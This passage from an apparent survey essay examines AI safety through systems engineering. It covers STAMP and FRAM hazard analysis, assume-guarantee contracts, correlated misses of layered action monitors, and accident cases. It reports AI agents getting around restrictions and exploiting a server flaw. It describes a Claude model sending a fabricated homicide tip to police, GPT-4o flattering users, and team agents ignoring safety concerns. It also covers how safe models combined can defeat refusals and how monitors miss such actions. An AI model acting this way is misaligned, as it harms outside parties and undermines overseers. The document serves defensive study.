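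- A company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitoring still fits the behaviour of the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually fill the codebase, so the standard for judging its work increasingly reflects its own earlier choices.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

A company could test the last pattern cheaply by planting errors in some changes, hiding the agent's explanation from half the reviewers, and comparing how many errors each group finds.

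Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other candidate patterns. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other turned out to be standard software quality management. Reporting the dropped patterns makes the remaining four more credible, since it shows that the team did not keep every idea the method produced.

They acknowledge weaknesses in their use of FRAM. Hollnagel designed it for observing how people actually work, but they had only documents about how work is supposed to be done. FRAM analysts also normally assume that technology is predictable. This is a poor assumption for an AI agent, so their analysis does not make it.

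FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines working as well as they can under imperfect conditions, and that no part of the system works against the controls. This assumption is already doubtful for AI agents, because Carlucci and colleagues used company reports that include cases of agents getting around restrictions. The four patterns can occur without an agent intending to evade controls, but an analyst using FRAM alone couldn't estimate how much worse they become if an agent exploits them.

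### From possible hazards to priorities

Nobody has confirmed that these hazards occur inside a real company. Carlucci and colleagues present them as consequences of the structure they reconstructed and want developers to check each one against their actual controls. They don't rank the hazards by severity or likelihood because they had no incident histories or figures on code reviewers' workloads. Inventing numbers would have been worse, but a safety manager who receives 50 gaps, eight hazards, 35 types of loss scenario and four patterns of drift has no indication of where to start.

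They argue that tests of a model's abilities or behaviour would have revealed none of this. That is true, but the comparison is weak, because such tests are not meant to show things like who is allowed to pause a model. An ordinary internal audit would be a stronger comparison. Auditors routinely look for unassigned duties and unreviewed exceptions, and they might have found several of the same gaps without STECA or FRAM.

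Developers can at least test for the drift pattern. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the time between an alert and a response. If exceptions pile up and review quality falls as use of the agent grows, the pattern is probably real. If both stay steady while use doubles, that is evidence against it. Because detailed figures could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to a designated auditor.

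### An AI with goals of its own

STAMP can represent a part that resists control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines a basic control loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. For each part of the loop (the overseers, the system, and the routes for commands and feedback), it lists how an AI could cause people to lose control. Engineers can read the table from a hazard back to its causes, while regulators can read it from a property of AI to its effects.

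This account treats misalignment as a source of error in the overseers' process model. Suppose developers want an AI to pursue goal X, but training gives it a slightly different goal, X′, and no test distinguishes the two. The overseers believe that the AI pursues X, so they won't intervene when they need to. The Moerdijk operators made the same kind of error when they believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. The account therefore connects a property of the trained model to what people outside it do. It does not help anyone train an AI to pursue X, and Barrett and colleagues state that their framework isn't meant to solve alignment.

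Several of the scenarios involve an AI that would obey if anyone gave the command. A company may depend on it so much that nobody is willing to switch it off. A government may relax its rules after a few years without accidents, even though the lack of accidents may have been luck. In another scenario, the AI refuses a command because obeying would put the system in a hazardous state, so refusal is not always the dangerous outcome.

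Barrett and colleagues also adopt Leveson's view that controls often weaken gradually until an event exposes several weaknesses at once. To counter this, they propose regular audits and a safety check whenever someone changes the system.

However, the framework covers only one type of control loop during operation. It omits much of what distinguishes the whole-system view, including managers and regulators as controllers in their own right and groups of AI agents that affect one another. The only worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agents search chats for bomb threats. The paper reports that many rows of the general table applied to this example, but a list broad enough to fit most cases could do that without revealing anything new. As evidence that STPA is useful for AI, the paper relies partly on *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, in which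 STPA identified causes that less structured methods may miss.

### A safety case without a description of the system

Analysts can't trace interactions if they don't know what the system consists of. This problem came up when outside experts examined a 2025 safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned the model Gemini 2.5 Pro and the risk of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed the model fell short.

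Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0 rather than STPA. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check every step from evidence to conclusion and look for doubts that could overturn the conclusion.

The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. Nor could they tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They had to build their own model of the system and work out how it could cause harm. They recommend that developers supply such a model, and give Leveson and Thomas's control structure as one suitable form.

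The missing description also weakens the evidence from the tests. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. A model may do better with tools and a long memory than it did in the test, and nobody can judge how closely the test matched real use without knowing what system surrounds the model in real use.

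The reviewers' attempt to refute DeepMind's theory directly is less convincing. They cite two software accidents that caused great damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure meets that definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the financial threshold. Neither accident would clearly meet DeepMind's higher bar of significant harm to humanity. The accidents do show that one change through a trusted channel can do enormous damage when ordinary checks fail, which an analysis of the model's abilities would not reveal.

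The review is not independent support for the other work on loss of control, because Barrett and Fillingham also wrote the 2025 STAMP framework, and Fillingham and another reviewer, James Walpole, worked on the study of coding agents. The review may also hold DeepMind to too high a standard. The reviewers applied the rigour appropriate to a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case for one or had published it only as research. They write that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing description before spending months on the rest.

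## Can parts that are each safe make an unsafe whole?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not trace interactions because they did not know what the system consisted of. Systems-safety engineers would say that knowing the parts and testing each one thoroughly would still not have been enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) repeats Leveson's point that accidents can happen while all components follow their specifications. (AUC is a standard performance score for models.) The paper argues that good benchmark results, including those for safety and alignment, are necessary but do not establish that the system is safe, because they are properties of only one component, the model.

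### What counts as an interaction hazard

To state the definition of an interaction hazard exactly, let R be the set of runs that the system can produce in its environment, H the set of runs that reach the hazard, and Sᵢ the set of runs in which component i meets its specification. There is an interaction hazard if

R ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ∩ H ≠ ∅

This means that at least one possible run breaks no specification and reaches the hazard anyway.

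The answer depends on the sets Sᵢ, whose contents people choose. The double refund is an interaction hazard because the refund tool's specification requires only that it pay requests up to €200. If the specification also capped the total paid on each order, the same payment would be a component failure, although the retailer would still lose €80. Adding "never contribute to a hazard" to every specification would reclassify all interaction hazards as component failures, but it would make nothing safer, because nobody can build or test a part from such an instruction. If no part had a specification, none could violate one, so every hazard would be an interaction hazard.

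A sceptic can fairly reply to Leveson that many interaction hazards are just badly written specifications, though a stricter specification helps only if the component has the information and the means to meet it. The refund tool could meet a cap on total refunds because it has the live payment log, but the model could not because its record may be hours old. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding commitments for AI agents, describes a similar gap between a specification that a machine can meet and a requirement about the world. For example, a record that a payment was within budget doesn't establish that the service charged no extra fees.

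When someone reports that safe parts made an unsafe whole, it helps to ask whether a stricter specification for one part would have prevented the problem, and how much useful behaviour it would also have ruled out.

### Checking the parts and how they fit

Software engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to work out when checking each part separately is enough. Each component gets a contract (A, G), where A lists what the component assumes about its surroundings and G lists what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives an example close to the refund assistant. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that it issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the policy service supplies invalid information, the agent can issue a refund of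 any size without breaking its contract.

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory at book length. The theory is attractive mainly because, if each part implements its own contract, the parts together implement the combined contract. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) also relies on this property. Engineers therefore need to check that each part meets its contract on its own, that every assumption is covered by another part's guarantee or by a known fact about the environment, and that the guarantees together rule out the hazard.

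Contracts for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | The refund tool logs every payment | The record shows every refund made before last midnight |
| Model | The record shows every refund made so far | Requests on an order never add up to more than the retailer owes |
| Refund tool | Requests on an order never add up to more than the retailer owes | It pays each request up to €200 once and logs every payment |

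The model assumes the record is complete up to the present, but the database guarantees it only up to midnight. An engineer can find this mismatch by comparing two cells of the table, without running anything. If the database guaranteed a current record, the contracts would fit, and testing the parts separately would be enough as long as the model handled one request at a time.

Contracts strengthen the case for working on components, because Leveson's objection applies to checking parts without checking how they fit together, and contracts make that second check explicit. A component-layer map that lists the parts, or the interventions on them, leaves out what each part assumes and what it guarantees.

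Contracts can also involve probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for AI agents. The first compares a plan with the user's intent and the rules, the second checks whether the agent is in a situation it is certified for, and the third monitors the agent's movements or actions as they happen. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If layer i's guarantee holds with probability pᵢ, the probability that all the guarantees hold is at least 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ), however their failures are related. Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%. The bound weakens as parts are added, falling to 70% for thirty parts at 99% each.

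### Why language models resist contracts

Formal verification needs a mathematical model of the system, a model of its environment and a precisely stated property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) traces the difficulties of verifying AI to these requirements. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) still listed as a research question how verifying a component of an AI system would "lift" to the whole system.

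Language models make them especially hard to meet. Nobody writes a full specification of a model's behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover their capabilities afterwards. The company that provides the model may also update it outside the control of the firm that uses it, so the retailer's contract for its model may describe a model it no longer has.

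A developer can instead measure how often a model misbehaves and use that rate as a guarantee. But the rate holds only for inputs like those tested, and the scaffold or another agent may supply very different ones. Bensalem and colleagues list related problems as unsolved, including how to estimate these rates when an agent's runs are not independent, how to handle drifting conditions, and how to extend the contracts to several agents.

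Xiao and colleagues avoid much of this by writing contracts for the agent's tool calls rather than all of its output. Their system, ContrAgent, turns each contract into a small program that checks every call and blocks those that break the rules. It can require approval before a refund or limit the number of refunds in a session. It also distinguishes failed assumptions from broken guarantees. In the refund case, an outdated record is a failed assumption, and an error by the model is a broken guarantee. This kind of checker works well for payments, but it can't detect whether a polite, well-formed reply will mislead a customer about their rights.

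### Two safeguards that each miss 1%

Assume-guarantee reasoning is about parts that must all work. But safeguards are often redundant, so harm gets through only if they all fail, and the chance of that depends heavily on how their failures are related.

Suppose the retailer has two filters against fraudulent claims, and each misses 1% of them. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

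Each of the two filters misses 1% of fraudulent claims when tested alone, whether or not they tend to miss the same ones. If they fail independently, the second misses 1% of what the first misses, so 0.01% of fraudulent claims get through both, or 100 in a million. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 0.5% get through, or 5,000 in a million.

A map that lists the two filters separately does not show this difference, even if it gives each filter's miss rate. A reader would also need to know how often the second filter catches the cases that the first misses.

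In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven general reasons for failure, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that many techniques share reasons for failure. This judgement is theoretical and not based on measured failure rates, but the practical advice is sensible: adding a less reliable technique that fails differently may help more than adding another good one that fails in the same way.

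Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on checks that screen an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
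|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln(P)/ln(g), where P is the share that both checks miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two judges were equivalent to 1.2–1.6 layers, depending on the pair, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8–2.1.

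A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A crude blocklist missed 86% of the dangerous actions, but it stopped two or three that each panel missed, if actions that a judge referred to a human count as missed.

The figures come from a fixed set of actions, and nobody was trying to evade the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% on one set of unfamiliar actions. Yang also doesn't show why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge, which explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap in their failures, depending on how it is measured.

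Better judges may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Tightening each judge's individual specification could therefore help less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Requiring the second check to "catch 99% of what the first check misses" would work, but testing this requires both checks, and the result may no longer hold once someone replaces the first. Adding different kinds of checks can only increase the number of harmless actions that the agent can't carry out, because an action has to satisfy every check.

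Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations make this mistake. Companies often multiply failure probabilities that someone has merely asserted, and then ignore the risk because the result is so small.

### Models that are safe only on their own

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that two models together can do harm that neither does alone. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies but lacks skill. The capable model did the difficult, harmless-looking work, and the weaker model did the easy, harmful part. One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded in about 3% of attempts, but together they succeeded in 43%.

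The capable model never broke its own rules. It is more debatable whether the weaker model was "safe", since only its lack of ability kept it from doing the task alone. Two of the other weak models succeeded alone about a quarter of the time, and for one of them the best pairing raised the success rate only from 25% to 31%. The tasks were artificial, and another language model graded the results. All these models are now far out of date, so the percentages no longer apply, but the method does not depend on any flaw that a later version would fix.

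A stricter specification for the capable model could have prevented this only by making it refuse ordinary programming questions, because the requests it received contained no sign of what they were for. That would clearly not be worth the loss to its other users. Legitimate users would lose little if the weaker model refused, but its weights are public, and Jones and colleagues note that further training can remove such models' refusals. They suggest that developers test new models in combination with others and keep reassessing them after release, because each new model creates new combinations.

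### Teams of agents

In that experiment an adversary combined the models. Two later studies examined teams in which every agent was cooperative and ran on the same safety-trained model.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on twelve tasks. Ten tasks were to write business proposals for situations where real companies had faced legal action, and two were to write software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored teams lower on ethics, at 0.38 out of 1 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference.

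The transcripts suggest that this happened because a manager agent split the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical constraints, so the agents doing financial projections or web searches did not consider them. When some agents raised concerns by email, other agents ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

Using a newer model, Opus 4.5, almost closed the gap on the proposals and on software for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, but did not narrow it on a news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two OpenAI models they tried, though one followed the team's instructions so badly that the comparison is weak evidence.

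In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the two software tasks in more detail to look for causes and remedies. In the sepsis task, the software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

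With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, software built by a team of one manager and eight programmers had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 for two less capable models. On the news recommender, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

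Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the link was much weaker for the recommender.

Whether this is an interaction hazard depends on which specification applies. Each programmer could complete its module as instructed, and no module's instructions had to include the 95% target, so every part worked if those instructions are the specification. But if the specification is the developer's general standard of conduct for the model, an agent violates it by saying nothing when it sees its team's software missing dying patients.

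A stricter specification for one part helped here. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. With this remedy, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task, but a gap of 8 points remained for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. Neither telling every programmer to take responsibility nor having agents review each other's work was reliable.

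With this remedy, business scores fell as safety scores rose. That trade-off was almost automatic in both tasks, since catching more sepsis, for example, meant paying for more treatment. A single agent made the same trade-off, and most patients presumably would too. But a safety lead that can change anything could cause other problems in a real company, where developers often restrict agents to their assigned files for good reasons. The study also covered only Anthropic's models, and another Anthropic model read the transcripts.

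Larger groups can develop behaviour that is even harder to attribute to any one member. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions that no one had given them. The groups could become biased even though the individual agents showed no bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that this collective bias does not grow in proportion to the number of agents, so results from a small group may not apply to a large one. Requiring each agent to be unbiased would not prevent this, because each already is. Preventing the agents from adapting to one another might remove the bias, but it would probably also stop them from coordinating, which is usually the reason for putting them in a group.

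### A person and an AI

Human approval is one of the most common safeguards in AI safety maps, but a person and an AI together can do worse than one of them alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

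Two tasks from one of these experiments show how much the pairing matters:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why combining the two usually helped when people alone outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI alone outperformed people.

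The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each step.

These experiments measure performance, and poor performance is not always dangerous. In most of them, nobody wrote a specification for the person, so it also makes little sense to ask whether each part met its specification. A strict one would be hard to write. With the hotel reviews, a rule that people must always accept the AI's answer would raise accuracy from 69% to 73%, but it would end human oversight, even when the AI is badly wrong. The same rule would lower accuracy on the bird task from 90% to 73%.

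Giving people and AI separate parts of the task looks more promising. The 2026 analysis found better results when the work was divided this way, though the comparison was exploratory and other differences between the experiments could explain the result. A retailer could find out whether its approving staff add anything by testing the model alone, the staff alone and the two together on the same refund claims. Researchers seldom run all three tests, and only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone.

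## Did documented AI accidents come from the model or from its surroundings?

In most of those experiments, people answered test questions and nobody came to harm. Accident reports cover far fewer cases, but they describe real events. Three well-documented cases are a fatal crash of a self-driving test car in 2018, a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a false murder tip that an AI agent sent to the police in 2026. An independent agency investigated the crash. The main accounts of the other two come from the companies that built the AI, and those companies had an interest in how people understood the events. One way to find out what each layer contributed is to ask whether changing it alone would have prevented the harm.

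### A fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

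| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and then expects her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
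| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record that the pedestrian had been moving steadily across the road. It treated "other" objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, even though operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people and Uber trained them to watch for them.

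The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the danger and the operator had a chance to react. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, the software slowed it gently rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

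Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software detected the emergency. Braking could build up only slowly, so by a rough calculation the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had begun to brake at once. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, up to 20 m/s³, the same calculation gives about 23 mph.

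The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The engineers set it up this way because both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated its braking with 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed this feature.

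The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a machine stop watching it closely. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber had made this complacency more likely and harder to notice. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, because a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. Their few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so managers knew the rule alone was not enough. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department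 and no dedicated safety manager.

| Layer | Change to that layer alone | Would it have prevented the crash? | Heading on a component-layer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and prediction | Keep an object's earlier positions and expect people to cross anywhere | Probably | Model or surrounding software |
| Uber's emergency braking | Remove the one-second delay | Probably not, but the impact would have been slower | AI system |
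| Volvo's emergency braking | Leave it on | Probably | AI system |
| Operator | Watch the road | Probably | Human oversight |
| Company | Keep two operators, or monitor attention during the drive | Probably | Governance |
| State of Arizona | Approve tests only if the company has a plan for inattentive operators | Possibly | Regulation |

The first "probably" is based on Uber's own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. That version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But it contained several changes, so the simulation does not show that any one of them alone would have prevented the crash.

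Even the heading for the first row is uncertain. The classifier that mistook a woman for a vehicle was probably a trained network, but the rule that discarded her earlier positions looks like ordinary program design. Leaving Volvo's braking on is also hard to categorize, because it would have created new conflicts between Volvo's system and Uber's. Uber left it on after the crash, but first had to change its radar frequency and agree with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. A map would list "emergency braking" without mentioning either condition.

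The crash probably involved an interaction hazard, even though the operator broke the phone rule. The software reported no faults and followed its design, and Uber required operators to record unusual events on the tablet as soon as they safely could. An operator who glanced at the tablet for two or three seconds, as the rules allowed, might have missed the same pedestrian.

### An update that flattered its users

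On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions risks such as emotional over-reliance but no specific injuries.

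The update combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. One of the new signals came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could favour flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

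As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 1.2 points. Flattery then lowers the score by 1.8 points with one change and by 0.6 with two, but raises it by 0.6 with all three, so training starts to encourage it. Testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

This interaction took place within a single component. A diagram of the finished product would show one box labelled "model" both before and after the update, so an analyst would have to draw the training process, with the reward signals as separate parts, to show the problem. An interaction can therefore produce a fault that a test of the model alone could detect.

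OpenAI tested the combined model, but the tests it used to decide whether to release an update didn't include one for sycophancy. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI measured their reaction partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that it had used in training. If those ratings favour flattery, a model that learned to flatter from them will also tend to do well in the comparison, so the check could miss a fault that training had introduced.

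Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the user results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. Acting on the testers' doubts would have kept this version from the public. But OpenAI did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers usually have some doubts, a rule that any doubt blocks a release would also stop many good updates.

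Other single changes might also have worked. Leaving out the feedback signal would have removed one likely cause, although OpenAI couldn't say whether the remaining changes would have produced the same behaviour. A good test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, but this would have helped only if a bad result could block the release. A slower release would not have prevented the behaviour, but fewer people would have encountered it, because two days of monitoring after the full release were enough to reveal the problem.

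On a component-layer map, these changes would fall under model alignment, testing and staged deployment, and the decision to overrule the testers would fall under governance. OpenAI's first remedy would fall under the scaffold, although the fault was mostly in the model's weights. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software gives the model, because that was the fastest way to reduce the effect. It then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model.

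Whether the model met its specification depends on what counts as the specification. The model did not meet OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but it passed the tests that OpenAI used to decide on the release. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, which brings the tests closer to the Model Spec.

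### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing restricted data, and getting around limits on their tool for retrieving web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

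The case with the most public detail involves a police tip form. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page where the Philadelphia police ask the public for tips about an unsolved homicide, and it submitted a message posing as someone who might have seen a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

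Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days, until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police described the delay as two months and called it "unacceptable". A spam filter had kept the tip from reaching detectives. This was lucky, since nobody had set up the filter to protect the police from AI tests, and it could presumably hide a genuine tip too.

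| Layer | Contribution | Change to that layer alone | Would it have kept the tip from being sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Invented a witness's account | Train it not to deceive people outside the test | Yes, if the training worked in this unusual situation |
| Instructions | Did not rule out forms | Forbid all form submissions | Probably, if the model obeyed |
| Test environment | Gave access to live websites | Use saved copies of web pages | Yes |
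| Monitoring | Missed the tip for 72 days | Check every submission before it leaves | Yes, if the check recognised the problem |
| Company | Took nine more days to tell the police | Tell them the same day | No |

A component-layer map would put these five changes under the model, the scaffold, the AI system, monitoring and governance. Cutting off live websites is the most reliable of them because it works whatever the model writes. Anthropic did this for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes evaluations less realistic, since a saved page does not respond as a live one does. It also covers only evaluations. Some of the reported behaviour may have come from employees' everyday use of Claude, and customers use Claude on live websites too.

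The false tip alone does not show a tendency to get around restrictions, because the instructions did not forbid using forms. The other three kinds of behaviour are better evidence, since in each the model found a way past an obstacle. A model that does this will test the weak points in its surroundings, so adding another rule to the instructions may achieve less than it appears to. But the surroundings still determine what the model can reach, and the same tendency would not affect a police department if the model could open only saved pages.

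Monitoring was the weakest layer, even though Anthropic was searching for incidents at the time. It had disclosed in July that its models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and that Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found no further cases as severe as the four the company already knew about. A search for break-ins can easily miss a polite message on a public form, and the tip came to light almost three weeks later.

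Anthropic had also built a classifier that blocks a model's actions in real time, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It probably would not have stopped a tip like this one, because the test gave the model internet access on purpose. Someone who checked only whether the company had monitoring would have recorded that it did, without learning about this limitation.

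### One accident, several correct causes

Each of these accidents can pass for a failure of the model or for a failure of its surroundings:

| Case | A faulty part | A faulty connection |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | The software never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian | The software left the emergency to an operator whom it had not warned |
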